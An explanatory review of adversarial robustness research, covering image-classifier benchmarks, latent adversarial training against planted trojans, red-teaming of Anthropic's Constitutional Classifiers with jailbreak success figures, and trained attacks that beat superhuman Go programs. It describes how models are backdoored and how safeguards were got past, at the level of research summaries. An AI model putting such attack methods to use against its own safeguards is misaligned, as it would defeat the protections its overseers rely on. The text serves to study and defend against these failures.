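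Researchers can also measure concentration directly. For a given data distribution, let $h(\alpha, \epsilon)$ be the smallest share of inputs that can lie within $\epsilon$ of a set containing at least a share $\alpha$ of all inputs. Any model with an error rate of $\alpha$ then has a robust error of at least $h(\alpha, \epsilon)$. If someone finds one such set with only a small share of inputs within $\epsilon$ of it, $h(\alpha, \epsilon)$ can't be larger than that share, and concentration can't explain any robust error above it.

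On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a set that contained 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the nearest point in the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first general method, which covers the densest clusters of images with boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as the error set. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) used a simpler error set, everything on one side of a flat plane, and found sets with far fewer images nearby. The table compares the results with an adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is the share of images in the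 error set, and the second is the share of images from which an attacker can reach that set.

| Data and largest change per value | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9%, 18.1% | 5.2%, 6.3% | 12.7%, 53.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2%, 7.2% | 1.3%, 1.8% | 1.2%, 10.7% |

The trained CIFAR-10 network also makes more errors on unaltered images, so Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated their search for a larger error set. They found a set containing 14.2% of the images, which an attacker could reach from 29.2% of them, still well short of the network's 53.0%. On MNIST, their estimates were fairly close to the trained network's figure, which suggested that the network was near the limit. The later method's estimates did not suggest this. The later method is also more reliable, because it gave 84.18% on artificial bell-curve data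 where the exact answer was 84.13%, while the earlier method found nothing useful.

A plane works well because images vary much more in some directions than in others. If a model erred only on the very brightest photographs, an attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 couldn't brighten most photographs enough to cause an error.

No real model has errors arranged this way, and both teams warn that a learner might never find one that does. The measurements also do not use labels, so the error set may include images that any sensible model would classify correctly. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the errors of leading models tend to fall on images whose labels are uncertain, and restricting the search to such images gives more accurate limits. The figures in the table therefore rule out concentration alone as the explanation for attackers'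 success, but they do not prove that anyone can train a model with 6.3% robust error.

Newer work on larger images leaves the cause unsettled. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared the same pictures at several resolutions and estimated that each class occupies a share of the cube that shrinks at least exponentially as the number of input values grows. For classes this small, the lower bound on the probability in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem falls below zero, so it is uninformative. The volume estimates are rough because the researchers had a limited number of original images and made more by rotating, cropping and filtering them.

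Attacks still became easier at higher resolution. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool a model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and over 20 on AI-generated pictures. This was true even when comparing only the most robust model at each resolution. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

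Human vision provides another argument against applying the theorems to photographs. The limit Fawzi and colleagues proved holds for any classifier, including a person. If natural images came from a smooth function of very many random numbers, small perturbations would change people's answers too. People seem to cope with perturbations that fool networks, so either that model of images is wrong or the number of underlying dimensions is modest. Fawzi and colleagues assume that people are robust and do not test it.

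Their estimate for CIFAR-10, based on an image generator with 100 random inputs, implies that for a quarter of the images, a perturbation one tenth the size of the image is enough to change any classifier's answer. A perturbation about a fiftieth that size was enough to change the answer of the adversarially trained network they tested, so the estimate leaves a lot of room for classifiers to become more robust.

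Where concentration holds, a model must be nearly perfect to be robust. On the 500-dimensional sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can reach 0.3, the width of the gap between the two spheres, only if the model errs on at most about one point in 100 billion. There, the claim that only a model that is right everywhere is safe is almost literally true. Nobody has shown this for photographs, and the best measurements so far are consistent with an image classifier that makes ordinary mistakes and still resists small perturbations of most images.

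## How defended models do against attacks they were not trained on

The best image classifiers are still well short of that. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. In April 2026, its top model had an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An ordinary network scored 94.78% and 0.0%. The network Madry and colleagues trained in 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so adversarial training has improved a lot. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench against the same perturbations is 42.66%.

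RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds an attack that works better. One model from 2021 dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% this way. Another, MeanSparse, dropped from 75.28% to 73.10% and lost first place. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) still calls MeanSparse the most robust model, based on its older AutoAttack score.

The record has stood since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same model first, and all 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected for this perturbation set date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, but the team that set the record also found reasons to expect slow progress.

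### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images each. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the main formula is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

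where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects $E$. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The record model used a little over $10^{21}$.

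To find out what made up the last 10%, the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model got wrong. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to classify them. They judged 727 to be invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed the labeled object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to where the formula levels off.

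On images this small, a perturbation set of 8/255 includes some images whose correct answer has changed, and a model that scored 100% would be making invariance errors on them. These invalid images explain only part of the record model's shortfall. With them removed, the model scores 79.49% and people score an estimated 96.46%. The human figures are rough because they come from three members of the team looking at images designed to fool a network rather than a person.

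Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models for this perturbation set average 93.65% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.50%. The same comparison gives a gap of 13 points on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100. Part of the gap arises because the robust models use older network designs. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of the same design, the average gap ranged from 4 to 14 points across the four leaderboards.

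### Changing the kind of perturbation

All of these robust accuracies come from attacks within the perturbation set the models trained on. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models under other conditions. CIFAR-10 models trained on the 8/255 limit faced six other attacks: one that can change each value by up to 12/255, one that limits the total Euclidean change, one that shifts colors, one that slightly warps the image, and two that limit how different the image looks, as measured by a neural network.

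The record holder at the time had a robust accuracy of 70.7% against the attack it trained on and averaged 35.8% against the other six. Bartoldson and colleagues later scaled up its training recipe. On blurred, foggy or differently collected pictures, its robust accuracy against the familiar attack dropped to 44.4%, though its accuracy without any attack also fell, from 93.2% to 76.0%.

A quickly trained network from 2020 scored 43.3% on the familiar attack and 24.8% on the six others. The 2023 model scored 27 points higher on the familiar attack and 11 points higher on the others, so about two fifths of the improvement carried over to them. Even that overestimates how well the improvement generalized, because one of the six attacks is just a larger version of the training perturbation. Across all the models, robustness to limits on pixel change poorly predicted robustness to warping, recoloring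 and the perceptual attacks.

There were exceptions. A 2020 model that ranked 70th on the familiar attack, with 53.8%, averaged 46.2% on the six others and came third overall. A system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one scored 69.5% on the familiar attack and averaged 46.7% on the others. How a model is trained therefore affects how much of its robustness carries over to other attacks, but the leaderboard's main number doesn't measure this.

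An earlier benchmark, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), measured the same thing on larger photographs. It introduced attacks that add fog, snow or striped noise to an image, or alter its JPEG compression, and included two existing attacks, one that warps the image elastically and one that concentrates changes on a few pixels. The fog and snow are adjusted to cause errors, and light snow placed this way fooled networks more often than heavy random snow.

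A raw accuracy would make a weak attack look like a strong defense. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each model $M$ with the best that networks trained against that very attack could do. For an attack $A$ at six strengths $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

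where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack and ATA is the accuracy of the specially trained network. A score of 100 means that the model does as well against an unforeseen attack as if it had trained for it. The table shows networks trained on a limit per pixel value, tested on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Largest change per value in training | Accuracy, no attack | Score, same kind of attack | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
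|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A little adversarial training tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, so the training generalized to some extent. When the training limit rose past 8/255, the networks did better on the familiar kind of attack but worse on the rest. Training against attacks with a limited total Euclidean change worked best, with a mean score of 50.7. Those networks got about half the protection that training for each attack would have given them.

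These scores come from an earlier version of the benchmark, which researchers have since replaced. The current version, by Max Kaufmann and colleagues, has nineteen attacks that don't fit the usual limits on pixel change, eighteen of them new. The researchers intend these attacks only for testing.

Average accuracy across attacks also overstates how well a model would withstand a real attacker, who can choose whichever attack works. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Against the attack and strength that lowered its accuracy most, each model did worse than random guessing.

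Averaging over images also hides the ones that are especially easy to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones that a model was likely to find borderline. After adversarial training, they searched for perturbations that would make the network return the original label. This worked on 91% of the images whose wrong label the network had learned, while a standard attack on ordinary images succeeded 37% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the danger, because the network had to memorize these labels even though similar images pointed to different ones, and such exceptions would be expected to be unstable.

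### Training on several kinds at once

One response is to train on more kinds of perturbation. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) altered each training image once per kind of attack, then trained either on all the altered versions or only on the one with the highest loss. Neither method produced a network as robust to each kind of attack as a network trained only on that kind. On MNIST, training against three kinds together gave a robust accuracy of only about 50%.

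They also proved that the conflict can be unavoidable. In a simplified version of their example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the first input value always equals $y$. Another 10,000 values are noisy, each with a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 1.

- If the attacker can change every value by up to 0.06, a model can rely on the first value alone and never be wrong.
- If the attacker can instead make changes that add up to at most 2, the first value is useless, because the attacker can flip it. But the sum of the noisy values has a mean of $300y$ and a standard deviation of 100, and the attacker can move it by only 2. A model that uses the sum is right about 99.9% of the time.
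- If the attacker can choose either method, no model works. Lowering the noisy values of a positive example by 0.06 produces an input that starts with $+1$ and has noisy values with a mean of $-0.03$. Flipping the first value of a negative example produces exactly the same kind of input.

In the third case, robust accuracy can't exceed 50%, even for someone who knows exactly how the data are generated. Understanding the labels better would not help, because the attacked input no longer contains enough information to recover the label. Photographs may not behave this way, so the theorem doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for them.

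Later training methods have improved on the 2019 results. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) looked for the worst input with a single search that could switch between kinds of perturbation at every step, instead of running one search per kind. On CIFAR-10, this gave 47.0% accuracy against three kinds of attack together. The model was trained on all three, so the result shows wider coverage rather than robustness to unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues found that training against more attacks did not easily improve the score on unforeseen ones.

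### Training on a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace the list of kinds with one perturbation set that would contain them all: every image that looks nearly the same as the original to a person. Nobody has a formula for that, so they approximated it by comparing how a neural network responds to the two pictures,

$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$$

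where $\phi(x)$ collects the network's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute from an image, after rescaling. A slight shift of the whole picture changes many pixels but few of these activations. They then used ordinary adversarial training, with all images within a fixed distance $d$ as the perturbation set.

On five kinds of attack that it had not trained on, the model's accuracy was more than double that of the next best model, counting an image as correct only if the model withstood all five. It still misclassified most attacked images. This is better evidence of generalization than the multi-attack results, because none of the five attacks were used in training. However, the method uses a network to measure the distance, so the perturbation set will be wrong wherever that distance doesn't match what people see.

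*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) proves a bound on how much robustness a model can lose when it faces a broader attack than in training. The loss is smaller for some unforeseen attacks if the model's features vary little across the altered versions of each training image. The paper therefore adds a penalty for this variation during training. The penalty improved perceptual training by 21% on attacks that use the perceptual distance, and achieved the best result at the time against a combination of four other kinds of attack.

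### Perturbing the activations instead of the input

Perceptual training still requires finding an actual image that causes an error, and some failures are almost impossible to find that way. Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a trojan, a hidden rule such as "whenever this patch appears, answer wrongly". The model behaves normally without the patch, and a trainer who doesn't know what the patch looks like is unlikely to find it by searching.

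Latent adversarial training is meant to reach such failures without finding the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into early layers $f$, which turn an input into activations, and later layers $g$, which turn the activations into an answer. Training then goes like this:

1. The trainer runs an ordinary example $x$ through the early layers, which gives the activations $f(x)$.
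2. A search finds the small change $\delta$ to those activations that makes the final answer as wrong as possible.
3. The trainer adjusts the weights of the whole network so that the answer is right despite the change.
4. The process repeats with new examples.

As a formula, with loss $L$, correct label $y_i$ for each example and a limit $\epsilon$ on the change, this is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

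The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that $\delta$ is added to the activations rather than the input. The altered activations might not correspond to any possible input, which is intentional. Activations represent a picture or sentence more abstractly than pixels or words do, so a search among them may switch on the part of the network that carries out the planted rule without finding the patch. To keep the search realistic, Casper and colleagues kept every activation within the range seen in normal use.

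The researchers planted eight trojans in an image classifier and continued training it on clean ImageNet data with each method. They then tested it on the trojans and on 18 unforeseen attacks from Kaufmann's benchmark. They measured the area under a curve of the best available trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more for both the unforeseen attacks and the trojans that used a patch. For trojans that used a natural feature of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%.

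In this experiment, ordinary adversarial training left most of the saved versions of the network less robust to the 18 attacks than the network was before it. Kang and colleagues had seen improvements with related attacks, and some of Casper's runs also improved, so the result seems to depend on the training settings.

The gains on text were smaller. For a classifier that detects descriptions of people getting hurt, the latent method beat ordinary adversarial training by about 1%, both on human-written attacks and on trojans. The team also trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion weights, to forget both unwanted text and planted trojans. The latent method removed the trojans better on one dataset, but ordinary adversarial training removed the same trojans better on another. With some settings, either method could entrench a trojan further.

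The trainer also has to choose which layer to perturb and by how much, and a distance between activations has no obvious meaning to guide the choice. The experiments therefore show some protection against failures that nobody had listed, but no dependable way to get it. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Sheshadri and colleagues tested them later in 2024, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They aimed the internal perturbations at specific harmful behaviors and got better protection than a strong adversarial training method, with far less computation.

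### Classifiers trained on a written rule

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that most published defenses have failed against attackers who adapt to them, often with methods that already existed. They add that progress is harder to measure on language models than on images. Language models have no equivalent of the RobustBench number, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Automated attacks are also still weaker than skilled humans, so a model that passes an automated test may look safer than it is.

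Anthropic therefore tested one of its defenses mainly by paying people to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which leaves the language model unchanged and adds two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

Both classifiers learn from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content, such as chemical weapons (forbidden) and ordinary chemistry (allowed). A language model writes many requests and answers for each item on the list. Software then translates and rewrites them, including in the styles of known jailbreaks, and the classifiers train on the results together with harmless text. To change the rule or respond to a new attack, the developers edit the list and generate new data.

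The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. With them, the system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary user traffic and required 23.7% more computation. Human testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic put the improved version online for a week in February 2025, and four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

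Cunningham and colleagues described the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026. One classifier now reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save computation, a simple first check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a more computationally intensive one. Part of the checking uses probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the language model's activations. The complete system uses about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the new classifier on everything, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, people found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

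This is the best-measured defense for language models, and it probably combines both kinds of success. The training data deliberately cover known styles of attack, and retraining covers more as testers find them. But the classifiers also stop most attempts by people inventing new approaches, which a list of old jailbreaks alone would be unlikely to achieve. The task is also narrower than general robustness. The classifiers only have to recognize a few dangerous subjects and can refuse when in doubt, whereas an image classifier on RobustBench has to give the right answer every time.

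### Larger models and longer reasoning

Language models keep improving as they grow, but Gleave (2024) reported in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that size alone did not reliably make them more robust. The tests used models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, which had to classify text, for example as spam or not. In the spam task, the attack success rate fell from around 90% to 10%, but the model had to grow nearly a thousandfold. On some other tests there was little improvement.

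Adversarial training had a steadier effect. Each doubling of the computation used for it roughly doubled the computation an attacker needed for the same success rate, though the defender still used orders of magnitude more than the attacker. The training also helped models of every size resist a stronger version of the same attack. When the researchers changed where in a message the attacker could add text, smaller models lost most of the benefit and larger ones kept more of it. This attack differs only slightly from the one used in training, but the result is evidence that size helps a defense generalize.

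*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the full study published by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues in 2025, reached similar conclusions. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to learn, though each example took more computation. Attackers had the advantage at every size tested, but the trends suggested that defenders might overtake them with much larger models. In 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used altered pictures to fool commercial models far larger than any in this study, so size alone has not solved the problem.

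Reasoning models may also resist attacks they were not trained on by spending more computation on each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this by letting OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell toward zero. Since the researchers had not prepared the models for any particular attack, this comes closer to proactive robustness than most results from adversarial training.

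The main exceptions were requests where the rule was unclear enough that people might also disagree about whether an answer was allowed. More reasoning did not reliably stop the attacks in these cases. Longer reasoning seems to help a model apply a clear rule consistently, but it can't determine what an ambiguous rule requires.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models, as long as the attacker cared only about the final answer. If the attacker could also read the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each additional step could contain forbidden content.

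## What Go programs show about patching one pattern at a time

The board game Go has clear rules, and anyone can check who has won. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both with one move. Most rule sets also have a superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

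Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because it ought to be one of the easiest places to build a robust system. The best programs play far better than people. An attacker can only make legal moves, so the trainer knows exactly what the attacker may do, unlike the trainer of a learned judge. Robustness shouldn't reduce ordinary skill either, since the point of the game is to withstand an opponent. The programs also learn by playing against themselves, and an idealized version of this self-play provably converges to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

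Most of the experiments use KataGo, a free program by David Wu. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates which next moves are most promising and how likely each player is to win. A search then plays out the promising moves and applies the network to the positions they lead to. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, the KataGo of 2022 was already much stronger than the best human players.

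### Training an attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, which required a running copy of KataGo but no access to the weights. At first, the attacker would have lost every game against a strong opponent and learned little, so the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo. They switched to later versions as it began to win, and then let KataGo search more.

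A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker got KataGo to pass while the count still favored the attacker. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the protected version, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the protected KataGo played without search. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

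For most of a game it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that, from a human attacker's perspective, the program plays elsewhere while the ring is in danger, often making the small, slack moves of a player who is far ahead.

The attacker is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring attack without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, Pelrine beat a top bot on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

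Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman, even though it was still predicting KataGo's replies. People have since beaten several more programs by hand with the same attack.

### Three attempts at a defense

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-built positions with a ring attack under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as players found other kinds of ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the patched network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues resumed training the attacker against the patched network, the attacker started winning again with slightly different rings.

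Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions, which had received more than twice as much of this training. In February 2024, Wu added positions from their first attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues then beat the May 2024 version with a larger, more oblong ring. They report that retraining the original attacker raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defense.

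Their second defense automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. Games against frozen attackers made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than Wu had used. Each repaired version soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on, and it also beat all the earlier attackers.

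The ninth attacker, trained with 26% as much computation as the final version, still won 42% of its games against it at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. With less than 5% of the final version's computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, again with a ring. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply.

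For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo and most similar programs use. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighboring points, while a single layer of a vision transformer can combine information from anywhere on the board. The program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. An attacker retrained against it won 78% of games at twice that amount of search.

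The first two rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defense | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
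| Nine rounds, ninth attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, fresh attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program in the table lost many games to an attacker trained against it, even when it searched enough to play at least as well as top humans. The attackers trained for different lengths of time, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the defenses.

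The covering theorems suggest that a modest number of examples would be enough in theory, but finding the attacks in Go took most of the computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

### The gift attack

One attack in the table does not involve rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by training from an early, less specialized version of the original attacker, using 6% of KataGo's computation. In these games, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason. KataGo could normally capture the stone that took them right away, but here that would recreate an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids. The attacker has arranged the board so that, because KataGo cannot recapture, one of the attacker's effectively dead groups survives.

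KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network's input marks each move that superko forbids. But when Wu examined the network's raw outputs in these positions, the predictions stayed the same whichever superko rule was in force. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralizes, because the rule hardly ever affects the right move and the same shape often appears in ordinary games, after a different order of moves, where giving up the stones is harmless.

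The damage from the gift attack is only two or three moves away, so a deeper search usually finds it. This is probably why the attack loses its effectiveness at high visit counts while the ring attack keeps working.

### Why rings are hard

Tseng and colleagues set out to test Wu's explanation of the ring attack. The explanation starts from how a convolutional network could count liberties. Each layer passes information only a short distance, so a natural method is to pass a running count from stone to stone. Suppose 20 stones form a chain and each touches one empty point of its own. The count is 1 at the first stone, 2 at the second, and 20 at the last, which is correct.

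If the 20 stones form a ring, there is no last stone. The count returns to the first stone and continues to 40 and then 60. A group that is about to run out of liberties therefore looks very safe. To avoid this, the network would have to track where each part of the count came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one in a thousand games. The simple method is right in all the others, so the network would gain little in training by replacing it.

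KataGo solves some capture problems in which a surrounded group has liberties of its own, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats this as a sign that the counting explanation is incomplete. Wu replied that KataGo gets such problems wrong specifically when a large ring is present. In many of the misjudged positions, breaking the ring is enough to correct the network's estimate, even if the inner group stays surrounded.

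The vision transformer is a more serious problem for this account. It doesn't have to pass information from neighbor to neighbor, yet it also misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. The original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Local counting therefore can't be the whole cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

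Network design may still matter somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on human games. On 24 recorded games of the original attacker, this lowered their measure of the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. Recorded games can't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it, and the earlier defenses also looked good until someone trained an attacker against them.

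The other half of Wu's account, the shortage of examples, doesn't depend on the type of network. Tseng and colleagues likewise suspect self-play. A program that only plays itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so its mistakes about rings aren't exploited or corrected.

Adding examples by hand helps, but there are too many cases to cover, as Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The groups in a capturing race can have different numbers of liberties, some of them shared, and large or small eyes. Three or four groups may be involved, and repeated captures can complicate the count. Each of these features multiplies the number of combinations. Ordinary self-play explores the combinations reasonably well for ordinary groups, but it seldom produces the same fights with a ring in them, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't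 carry over well enough.

Even a sound rule of thumb can fail when a group of stones forms a ring. An eye usually isn't safe if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, because the opponent can then cut off and capture some of the stones around it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, both of a group's eyes fail this test, but the group survives because it loops around and connects through the far side. The shape also confuses people when they first see it, but Wu says they usually understand it soon after someone explains it, whereas a network needs many examples in many variations.

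### Where the programs stand in 2026

In the same interview, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu called the underlying problem unsolved, because a large enough ring with the right combination of other features can still fool the network.

Later in 2026, KataGo adopted transformers. They were still experimental in May, when KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) announced support for training them but not for playing with them. By about the end of July, the project had released strong transformer networks, and AI Sensei, a service that analyzes Go games, had switched to one and reported fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

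Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a ring attack. Their better reading in ordinary fights is weak evidence that they would survive one, since earlier programs were also excellent at ordinary fights. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked was much weaker and had no special training on rings, so its losses don't show whether these networks would lose too.

Ke Jie, a former world number one, still describes the weakness as real. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in August, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), that he had told livestream viewers that people can beat the best programs by playing dumb. He said the player makes messy moves and lets the program follow along until it loses, and that this works even if the program starts with nine extra stones. The report doesn't identify a current network, and Pelrine had done the same by early 2023, so Ke may have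 been describing older versions.

Without such tricks, the program has the advantage. The newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone head start in a three-game match in July. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

### A missing concept or a concept with gaps

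These results may mean that the programs have no concept of a group and rely instead on patterns that work for the shapes that come up in normal games. Tseng and colleagues lean toward this reading, writing that the best programs fail to represent a feature "that amateur humans easily learn", even after training on many positions where it decides the game. The attackers that beat the repaired versions often changed little more than the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. A person would see these as minor variations on the same trick and find them no harder to defend against.

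On the other reading, the program has roughly the right concept, with gaps that better training would close. A commenter on *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* says that the model "almost learned" the natural abstraction, the concept that best fits the structure of the game, and that training it to be robust would probably bring it closer. Wu's edited positions support this reading, since the network often judges the position correctly until the ring closes.

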